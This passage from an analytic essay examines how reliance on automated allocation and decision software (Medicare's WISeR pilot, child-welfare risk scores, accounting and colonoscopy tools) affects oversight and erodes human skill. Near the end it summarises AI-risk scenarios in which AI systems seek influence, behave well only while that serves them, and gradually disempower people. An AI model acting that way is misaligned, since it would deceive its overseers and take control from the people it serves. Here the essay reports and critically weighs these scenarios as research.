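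A simple calculation shows why that figure matters. Suppose a company would earn $1 million from justified denials alone. If it also makes unjustified denials and is penalized 10% of its pay, it still comes out ahead if the unjustified denials bring in more than about $111,000 before the penalty. With a 5% penalty, the threshold is about $53,000. Appeals, resubmissions and the threat of expulsion also reduce the gain, so the penalty isn't the only deterrent. But protection then depends mostly on patients appealing and on audits strict enough to deter a company, and it is too early to know how well either works.

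### What WISeR's first figures show

Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* says that 47% of one contractor's decisions in Washington up to 30 March were approvals. High denial rates may reflect unjustified refusals, incomplete paperwork, or the waste that CMS set out to stop. In a June letter, members of the House of Representatives asked CMS for each state's rates of approval, denial, dismissal and appeal (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). Even complete rates would not show how often clinicians rejected denials that the software suggested, which is the figure needed to test the safeguard.

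Approvals can be just as uninformative. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. An approval under that arrangement does not show whether the treatment met Medicare's rules.

Delay is easier to document than bad judgement. CMS tells companies to answer within three days, but one request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced a second release in October of more than 800 pages. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, found that the release included letters from CMS to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs and missing decision letters. CMS told Virtix that the company had "denial patterns that raise questions".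 Genzeon, the New Jersey company, accepted responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter in Arizona said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

A deadline can also make figures on response times misleading. A background paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) says that companies often meet the time limit with an initial denial, which forces the doctor to apply again. The records then show a prompt answer, although the patient is still waiting. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* includes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals. According to Hanson, the hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two weeks. Cantwell opposes the programme and hospitals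 lose income from it, but the complaints are consistent with the delays in CMS's own records.

The best data on treatment come from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% in the first six months. Volumes of services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the fall. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Denials may not explain the whole fall, because some doctors may have stopped applying for approval.

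### Why officials in one office disagree more than in another

The table compares what it takes to depart from each system.

| System | What the official sees | What disagreeing involves | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | Score of 1–20, after the first discussion | The team decides freely | Two decisions changed after high scores |
| Northampton County | Risk score with the case records | The supervisor decides freely | More action for the highest-risk children |
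| Allegheny County | Score of 1–20, with a default to investigate at the top | A supervisor's approval to close a top-scoring case | Staff followed wrong scores less often |
| Poland | One of three profiles | A change that the rules made difficult | Staff used discretion over the answers they entered |
| WISeR | A request that software has helped assess | A clinician gives up a denial that would earn the company money | No known rate of disagreement |

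Every system in the table leaves a person some say, so a formal right to disagree explains little by itself. Time helps people use that right. Members of the Douglas County teams had 12 minutes and several colleagues to help them form an opinion. A reviewer with a backlog and a three-day limit may have time only to check whether the software's reason sounds plausible. The same problem arises when a law requires human oversight but does not guarantee the reviewer time to do it.

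Officials also need information that the software lacks. The Allegheny screeners could compare a score with what the caller had just told them. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had only an application form and often overruled a tool that was more accurate than they were. But extra information does not guarantee good judgement. Grimon and Mills ran another randomised trial, with 4,681 families, in which workers could consult a score that summarised records they already had. They calculate in *Better Together?* (2025) that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment in California had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Caseworkers who ignore a score may again leave such reports uninvestigated.

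Blame tends to push decisions in one direction. If a team closes a case with a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, the score will be in the file. If it investigates a family with a score of 2 and finds nothing, the family has a frightening few weeks, but the team is unlikely to face an inquiry. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to close a case "because of the score", and both decisions that changed there moved towards investigation. In WISeR, the financial incentive is towards denial. A manager who wants honest disagreement therefore has to look at overrides in each direction separately, since staff may feel free to make only one kind.

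### What an override rate leaves out

To show that their staff think for themselves, agencies often cite how many recommendations the staff override. This number is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose four offices each handle 1,000 cases with software that is wrong in 50 of them.

| Office | Software errors corrected | New errors made by staff | Recorded overrides | Final wrong decisions |
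|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| South | 5 | 45 | 5% | 90 |
| East | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| West | 40 | 10 | 0% | 20 |

North and South have the same override rate, but South makes more than four times as many mistakes and would do better to accept every score. If staff correct c errors and make s new ones, there are c + s overrides and 50 − c + s wrong decisions, so the override rate doesn't show whether overrides reduce or increase errors. West's staff correct as many errors as North's, but they do it by adjusting the answers before the computer calculates a result, as a Polish clerk could. Their records therefore look the same as those from East, where nobody checks anything.

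Overrides are also hard to define in Douglas County, because the software there gave a score without recommending anything. There is no way to tell whether a team that closes a case with a score of 12 has overridden the software. An analyst could count every score above 10 as a recommendation to investigate, but the override rate would then depend on the cutoff the analyst chose.

Telling North from South requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In Allegheny County, a technical fault happened to make this possible, at least for errors of calculation. Even then, a correct override doesn't prove that the official understood the system. A Douglas County worker who dismissed a high score because she thought it reflected the father's criminal record might have been right about the child, but her reason was false, and she would have applied it just as confidently to the next family.

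## What happens to people's skills after years of relying on automation?

A caseworker who accepts a reliable program's recommendations may be using her time well while losing the ability to work without them. The checking rule was based on her catching 80% of errors. Suppose that after several years of leaving files unopened she catches only 40%. A check that costs 20 pounds then pays for itself only if the software is wrong in at least 5% of cases, up from 2.5%. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 4%, a check would have prevented 32 pounds of harm at her old level of skill, but now prevents only 16. Since that is less than the check costs, the rule still favors not checking, and applicants are harmed by errors she could once have caught, even though she never behaved unreasonably.

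Most of the evidence on whether skills decline like this comes from accountants, doctors and programmers, not from people who allocate housing or care.

### The cases left to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, gave the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. A plant in trouble is harder to control than one running normally, so the person who takes over needs more skill than the old job demanded. But automation has removed the daily practice that maintained that skill. After some years of watching, an operator who used to run the plant well by hand may perform like an inexperienced one.

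Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later operators would not have this advantage. She concluded that the most reliable systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the most spending on training.

Suppose the housing office's software decides 970 of the 1,000 applications it receives each year and sends the other 30 to an officer. Her cases involve problems such as mouldy walls, disputed custody or a missing certificate, and she no longer handles hundreds of ordinary cases to compare them with. Still, 30 hard cases a year give her some practice, and she can spend a week on each. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly where the software decides every case and then someone suddenly has to do the work by hand.

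### Seven years with the fixed-assets software

That happened at an accounting firm in northern Europe. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed 16 people about it between 2016 and 2020, some several times, for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), which calls the firm AccComp and the software FAMSyst. AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit studied does the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with large, complicated holdings of buildings and machinery.

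A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In AccComp's country, companies often deduct different amounts in their accounts and on their tax returns. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and in the first year deducts €10,000 in its accounts and €25,000 on its tax return. The machine's remaining value is then €90,000 in the accounts and €75,000 for tax, and an accountant has to keep track of the €15,000 difference. If nobody does so for several years, the difference grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mainly by doing it.

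AccComp introduced FAMSyst in 2008. The accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the software did the calculations, tracked the differences and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The software could display how it had processed the data, and AccComp made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date.

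In 2015 the managers decided to use a single accounting system across the company and dropped FAMSyst. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The managers had not realised how much of the fixed-asset work the old software did, or how heavily the accountants relied on it. The accountants went back to spreadsheets. The colleague responsible for their knowledge disliked the decision and soon left.

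Some months later, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. An accountant the researchers call Amy said she and her colleagues had not known that the software recorded them, or that anyone needed to. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm and long experience with fixed assets, was unsure how to do the task by hand. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from FAMSyst's report. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's vendor, who traced the missing differences and produced correct reports.

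The accountants asked for the automation back, but the managers thought the accountants, not a program, should have the knowledge. So the accountants opened old client files in an offline copy of FAMSyst and tried to work out from its spreadsheets how it had done the calculations. They read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software, their skills were clearly improving. The firm later tried to automate some of the more repetitive steps again.

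### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a vicious circle. Accountants could lighten the burden of fixed-asset work by practising, which would slowly make them faster, or by using the software, which helped at once. The software worked so well that they stopped worrying about it, and three habits weakened.

The accountants stopped following what the software was doing, rarely opened its explanations, and stopped keeping up with the rules. Amy recalled tuning out during internal training because the rules were already "thought out behind the software". The accountants also stopped checking the results, although they were legally responsible for them. Another accountant, Mary, pasted the software's suggested answers into her replies to the tax agency. Following the software's work, keeping up with the rules and checking results had also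 been practice, so the accountants' skill declined when they stopped. As they lost knowledge, the work would have become harder to do by hand, so they needed the software more.

A similar circle developed among the managers. The software saved time and the unit performed better, so they saw no business reason to insist on training. They encouraged most accountants to attend outside courses but did not require them to, and never tested what anyone knew.

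Nobody noticed that the accountants were losing their skills because nothing went wrong. Before 2008, the tax office often queried the firm's reports, but the queries almost stopped once the software removed the errors. The queries had been a nuisance, but I suspect they had also shown accountants what they had misunderstood. Managers could see that reports were correct and took less time, but they couldn't tell from this whether an accountant could have produced one without the software. The software's explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because accountants felt they could look up the reasoning whenever they needed it.

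The students in Skitka's flight simulator missed events because their aid sometimes failed. According to the accountants, FAMSyst did not fail, so more checking would have caught few errors or none, but the practice would have kept them able to do the work. The checking rule leaves out this practice and counts only the harm prevented in that case, so it undervalues a check that finds nothing.

Only four employees in the study had lost skills themselves, and they described the loss from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before 2008 or in 2015. The mismatched balance sheets are firmer evidence that something had gone wrong, but a badly planned changeover could explain part of the problem, since even a skilled accountant may miss a step if nobody tells her that it has become her job again.

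### Searching for polyps with the software off

Unlike the accounting case, medicine offers a count of how often people succeeded before and after they began using automation. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher share is associated with better cancer prevention.

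Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with examinations on "off" days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

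They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Chance is not the only other possible explanation, because the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload might have made the doctors less thorough. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the records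 do not show. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations.

The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The decline was largest at the centre with the best initial rate, where detection fell about 12 points from 39.7%. The researchers acknowledge that this could be a return to normal, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months whatever software a clinic uses.

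On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than on "off" days but less than before the software arrived. The researchers suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of such software, because they compare it with doctors whose unaided performance it has already damaged. But something else that winter, such as the change in patients, could have lowered detection on all days, and the software could have made up part of the loss. The figures fit both explanations. Three of the researchers described the study as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters in the journal, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the study.

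Three months is also very little time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. If the software did cause the drop, the doctors more likely got used to it and looked less carefully. The researchers suspect something similar, that doctors became less motivated and focused. That would be complacency carried over to days without the software, and it might disappear as quickly as it developed.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect lasts. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is a rougher measure,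 because doctors judge the size by eye and not every polyp is an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on "off" days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding adjusted Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore compatible with a small lasting decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

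Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also cite a study by Okumura and co-authors in which detection without the software did not decline after its introduction, but that study ran for three years, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

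### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Amy and Mary joined AccComp's unit around the time the software arrived. They could handle standard cases but had never gained Sue's depth of knowledge. All three struggled once the software was gone. Sue struggled because she had forgotten things she once knew, and Amy and Mary partly because they had never learned them.

People who have lost a skill need different help from people who never learned it. Someone who once knew a task may need only practice and a reminder, while someone who never did needs a teacher, who may have left. Yearly tests of the same person can reveal a lost skill, but a newcomer who learns nothing will show no decline. Identifying the skills she lacks requires comparing her with people who trained without the software.

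Over time, staff turnover makes skills that were never learned a larger problem than skills that were forgotten. Suppose an office has 20 caseworkers when it adopts the program, and 15% leave and are replaced each year. After seven years, about 0.85⁷ = 32% of the original staff remain, or six people. Even if none of the six has forgotten anything, the other 14 have never made an allocation without the program.

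*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments on how people learn with an AI assistant. In one, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI help did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of the engineers without help would have scored higher than the average engineer who had it.

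The researchers then studied recordings of the engineers' screens. Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem while using the assistant tended to keep what they learned, while those who handed the work over to it tended not to.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite overall result in a supervised experiment with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. But the gains went mainly to participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who used it to write text lost their gains when they had to work without it. In further trials with 1,222 participants, help improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

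So the three results agree more on how people used the assistant than on whether it helped. They don't prove that the way people used it made the difference, because participants chose how to use it, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out for the first two. People who ask for explanations may be keener to learn, and might have done well without the assistant. All these experiments also measured learning over a short period, not a career.

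A caseworker with a risk score has fewer options than these participants, because she cannot get explanations of concepts from a number. She can still practise her judgement on every case by reaching her own view before looking at the score, as the teams in Douglas County did. A newcomer on such a team hears experienced colleagues argue about a family before anyone opens the score.

Researchers do not yet know how well medical trainees who use AI will later perform without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that the software raised detection while trainees and less experienced doctors were using it. It calls the effect on their later unaided performance the priority for future research. In another of the letters about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky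 and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees may wait for marks on the screen and never learn to search systematically. The results from the less experienced Norwegians are only partly reassuring. Each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so none learned with the software from the first day, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

### Skills that are safe to lose

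People can lose many skills without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers with automatic cars who can no longer change gear by hand, and note that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. Similarly, few people would want a housing officer to practise adding up points on paper.

Van de Sande and colleagues make this case for colonoscopy. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, perhaps to exposing the whole surface of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the software is off or wrong. Their position is reasonable, but they go too far in saying that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening.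 The Polish researchers recorded fewer detections and did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

Office work provides some evidence that new skills replace old ones. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) describe mixed findings. Several studies found that auditors who used decision aids for a long time knew less. Another found no deskilling among employees who used a company-wide planning system, and another found that workers knew less about the task but made up for it by knowing more about the software. A study of digital government, the closest of these to allocation, found that greater use of computers raised the technical and, surprisingly, the social skills that the work required. Such requirements give staff a reason to acquire the skills but don't guarantee that they will.

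The AccComp case can also be used to defend reliance on automation. The software produced correct reports for the accountants for seven years, and the crisis came only when managers withdrew it without finding out what it did. Whether the firm lost overall depends on how the hours the software saved compare with the harm from two difficult years, which the interviews did not measure.

A skill seems safe to lose if nobody will need it to do the work when the software stops, to notice when the software is wrong, or to answer for the result. By that test, AccComp's accountants could safely forget how to calculate each year's depreciation by hand, as long as a spreadsheet could do it, but they still needed to know that someone has to record the differences. Similarly, a housing officer can forget the arithmetic but still needs to know how mould affects a child with asthma, which the formula does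 not include.

### How much carries over to allocation work

None of these researchers spent several years following people who allocate housing, benefits or care. The evidence from the child abuse hotline comes closest, but it compares senior workers with less experienced ones, so it can't show that anyone lost a skill or that the less experienced workers failed to develop one.

Of the jobs studied, accounting is the most like allocation. The accountants applied rules to the facts of individual cases, the rules changed from year to year, and the accountants remained responsible for results a program had produced. Colonoscopy depends on seeing and paying attention, so evidence from it is a better guide to how closely an official reads a file than to whether she understands housing policy.

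Allocation offices could lose skills for longer than AccComp did without finding out. AccComp's mistakes surfaced within months because its balance sheets did not match and the tax agency asked why. Wrongly refusing someone a flat creates no such mismatch, and the applicant often has no way of knowing that the office made a mistake.

Another difference is that allocation staff usually keep part of their old job, which may help preserve their skills. The Arkansas nurses still visited people after they stopped setting hours of care, and British transplant centres still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. The centres' doctors therefore still compare patients, and could probably take over more of the allocation than doctors who had made no such choices since 2018.

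Skill is also harder to measure in allocation. A depreciation figure is right or wrong, and a laboratory can confirm an adenoma, but two good caseworkers may disagree about Eve. An office could ask a panel of experienced colleagues to judge a set of old files and record their reasons. Its staff would judge the same files without the score, before the software arrives and every year after that, and the office would compare their answers with the panel's reasons. It could also give the files to newcomers. The first round has to come before the software because an office that starts after seven years, as AccComp would have had to, can no longer find out what its staff could do before.

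## When does reliance become dependence that is hard to reverse?

An office that never tested its staff before buying software may still be safe if it could stop using the software next week. Three questions show whether its reliance has become dependence:

- Can anyone find the system's errors without waiting for the system to report them?
- Could the office move to a different system?
- Could the office keep the service running with the system switched off and nothing to put in its place?

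An office may pass one of these tests and fail another. The accounting firm replaced its software without much trouble, then found that its staff could not do the work unaided. NHSBT's statisticians could find and correct errors in the liver score, and doctors still choose who gets some of the livers. But changes that the service's advisers had approved had still not been made more than five years later. In Arkansas, the nurses who had set care hours before 2016 could presumably have done so again, but a federal official told the state that this was not allowed. A rule can make a system hard to abandon even when people still have the skill to work without it.

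Some services can tolerate more disruption than others. A school district that assigns places once a year could spend weeks assigning them by hand, while a transplant service has only hours to place a liver.

### A checker who slowly gets worse

The rule for deciding whether to check a recommendation treated the checker's skill as fixed, but in the example below, which uses invented figures, that skill declines. The software is wrong in 5% of cases, a wrong decision does £1,000 of harm and a check costs £20. Checking is worth the cost only if staff catch at least 40% of errors, since 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20. They catch 80% when the software arrives, and each year they catch a tenth less than the year before.

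| Years since the software arrived | Errors that a check catches | Harm prevented per check | Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | £40 | 10 |
| 2 | 65% | £32 | 18 |
| 4 | 52% | £26 | 24 |
| 6 | 43% | £21 | 29 |
| 7 | 38% | £19 | 50, because checking has stopped |

Checking stops being worthwhile during the seventh year, although the software's accuracy has not changed. Wrong decisions then jump from about 30 to 50 per 1,000 cases. The office is unlikely to notice, because it found errors through those checks.

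Even in an office where people still check every case, staff turnover could cause a steady loss of 10% a year if a tenth of the checkers left each year and their replacements, who had never decided a case themselves, caught no errors. That assumption is extreme, and milder ones change the result. If the replacements caught 30% of errors, the average share caught would not fall below 40% until the sixteenth year, and if they caught 40%, it would never fall below that level. The seven-year figure therefore depends heavily on how well the office trains its new staff.

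The rule is also short-sighted, because it is based only on whether a check is worth its cost at today's level of skill. Suppose a training course in year seven could restore the catch rate to 80%, and the rate then declined as before. In an office with 1,000 cases a year, the checks made over the next seven years would prevent about £69,000 more harm than they cost. A course that cost less than this would be worthwhile overall, but the office would pay for it and applicants would receive most of the benefit.

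### What it costs to go back

Retraining is only part of the cost of leaving a system. Suppose the housing office pays £100,000 a year for its software, and a rival offers an equally good program at the same price. Moving the records, rewriting the procedures and running both programs side by side for a few months would cost £300,000, or £60,000 a year over a five-year contract. The present vendor could therefore raise its price to almost £160,000 a year before the office would save money by leaving. It could also keep the price and let the quality slip, which would harm applicants. An office can bargain over these costs before it signs, while several vendors still want its business, but it has much less bargaining power afterwards.

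Staff cuts make reversal slower as well as more expensive. Agencies often buy software to save on salaries, and the housing office loses much of that saving if it keeps its officers. If it dismisses them, going back means recruiting and training new ones, who will need time to gain experience however much the office spends.

A vendor can also control knowledge that the office needs. If only the vendor knows why each weight has its value and which updates changed it, a rival vendor cannot reproduce last year's decisions, let alone identify which were wrong. The accounting firm had to bring in its old vendor's consultants to learn what its records didn't show.

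Skills may disappear before the software arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop developing a human skill because they expect a machine to take it over. Students who expect software to replace caseworkers may train for other jobs, and the resulting shortage of caseworkers becomes a reason to buy the software. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it.

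Much of the loss can fall on people who had no say in the decision to automate. A county that stops training caseworkers keeps all the savings, but neighbouring counties can no longer hire its experienced staff, and colleagues elsewhere can no longer learn from its difficult cases. The county has no financial reason to count these losses, so it may automate more than is best overall.

### A model of disappearing knowledge

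The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) formally model this kind of spillover in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They distinguish general knowledge, which anyone can use, from knowledge of a particular case. A housing officer who visits Eve's flat learns about Eve, and may also learn something about mould and asthma that will help colleagues with other families.

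The model makes four main assumptions:

- A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge, and knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
- The same effort produces both kinds, but each person's contribution to general knowledge is so small that she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI supplies advice about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge.

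Better advice from the AI therefore gives people less reason to make an effort. Each person's decisions improve at first, but everyone contributes less to the common stock. If X is the precision of general knowledge, E the total effort, k the amount that a unit of effort adds and v the rate at which the world changes, next year's precision follows from

1/X(next year) = 1/(X + kE) + v.

Suppose v is 0.1 and X is 5. If effort adds 5 units a year, X stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI leads people to halve their effort, X falls to 4.3 after a year and would settle at about 3.9 if effort stayed at that level. But knowing about a case is less useful to someone with less general knowledge to apply to it, so people cut their effort again, which lowers X further.

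Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When little general knowledge is left, maintaining half as much takes only a quarter of the effort. If the elasticity is 2, people only halve their effort when knowledge halves, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and the remaining knowledge is gradually lost.

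Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but does not leave society stuck with none. Above 4, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, every society ends up with no general knowledge, and the AI's excellent advice about individual cases becomes useless. On fairly mild assumptions, long-run welfare therefore peaks at some limited level of accuracy and falls beyond it.

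In the model, pooling what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. A regulator could also withhold the AI's advice until knowledge recovered, then permanently limit its accuracy by adding noise. Few agencies would want to tell an applicant that they had deliberately made her assessment less accurate. A critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), calls the paper's remedy politically infeasible.

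The same critique points out that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that compulsory training makes effort less elastic, so a public agency that insists on it may be safe from the trap. The critique also objects to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. But Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that their main conclusions hold as long as the AI's contribution is not too strong. If AI generates some new knowledge without human effort, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it can still settle at a low level.

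In the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each cohort makes one choice about effort and disappears, whereas in a real office older colleagues teach younger ones. She argues that including this overlap would change the results about stability. The objection seems important for allocation, since new child welfare workers in Douglas County could learn from experienced colleagues in every meeting. But it is less reassuring for an office that has dismissed those colleagues.

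There is some evidence that people outside government are contributing less to public stores of knowledge. The critique cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues also report that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Neither finding shows that programmers know less, or that caseworkers would behave in the same way.

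Moving from many local offices to one national system may lose some local knowledge. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which replacing specialised local aggregators of knowledge with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. A national ranking may still be fairer than a regional one, as supporters of the liver scheme argued.

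### Drift without a breakdown

Some writers on AI risk go beyond the knowledge model, which is about what people know. They claim that institutions run by systems people cannot understand may gradually stop serving human interests, without any single failure that would make people intervene.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) begins *What failure looks like* by observing that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and he expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency.

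He argues that an institution first chooses a measure that roughly tracks what it wants, and its systems become very good at improving that measure. Eventually they find ways to improve it that do not help anyone. People notice and adjust the measure, which works for a while. As the systems grow more complicated, adjusting the measures becomes too hard for people, so they automate that as well. By then there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because many people are still getting richer. Countries that slow down fall behind the others.

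Medicare's approval programme is a small example of the early stages. Companies reportedly met their deadlines by issuing an initial denial, but people could see this and complain, and Medicare can change the measure. The case provides no evidence for the later stages, in which people can no longer fix the measures themselves.

Christiano's second scenario also assumes that training produces AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would behave well while that served them, and stop once society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Unlike Perrow's accidents, such a failure would leave behind powerful systems that people could not get rid of. A points formula or a school-matching procedure does not seek influence, so little of this scenario applies directly to the systems that allocate livers or school places today. Christiano's point about dependence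 applies more widely. He thinks that withstanding such a failure would take a large and perhaps very expensive effort to rely less on fragile machines.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, institutions would need people less, and people would then find it harder to steer them by voting too.

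They draw a comparison with rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but do vote. Strong institutions may therefore protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, at least while other people's labour still funds the system.

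The part of the argument most relevant to allocation concerns officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that human discretion affects how states apply even rigid laws, and that officials can question or refuse orders. The Polish clerks who recorded an ambiguous answer in the most favourable way were using that discretion to soften a bad rule. Software that gathered the answers itself would remove it. But Polish staff had earlier also used their discretion to favour applicants who were easier to place, so its loss would not hurt everyone.

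In their view, the process could leave people with no influence over the economy or the state, and perhaps end in human extinction. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that gradual accounts share the assumption that AI will progress without interruption while human influence shrinks. If progress stalled while offices still needed people for difficult cases, much of this process would stop.

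The evidence for this chain of events becomes thinner with each step.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People check a reliable system less | Experiments, mostly short and in laboratories |
| They lose the skill to check it | One accounting firm, and mixed results from colonoscopy |
| Their employer struggles without the system | The same firm, which was recovering after about two years |
| A whole community's knowledge shrinks | A theoretical model, and less activity on two websites |
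| Institutions stop serving people's interests | Historical comparisons |
| Nobody can reverse the change | None, so this step is conjecture |

### Prices, experts and other things people don't understand

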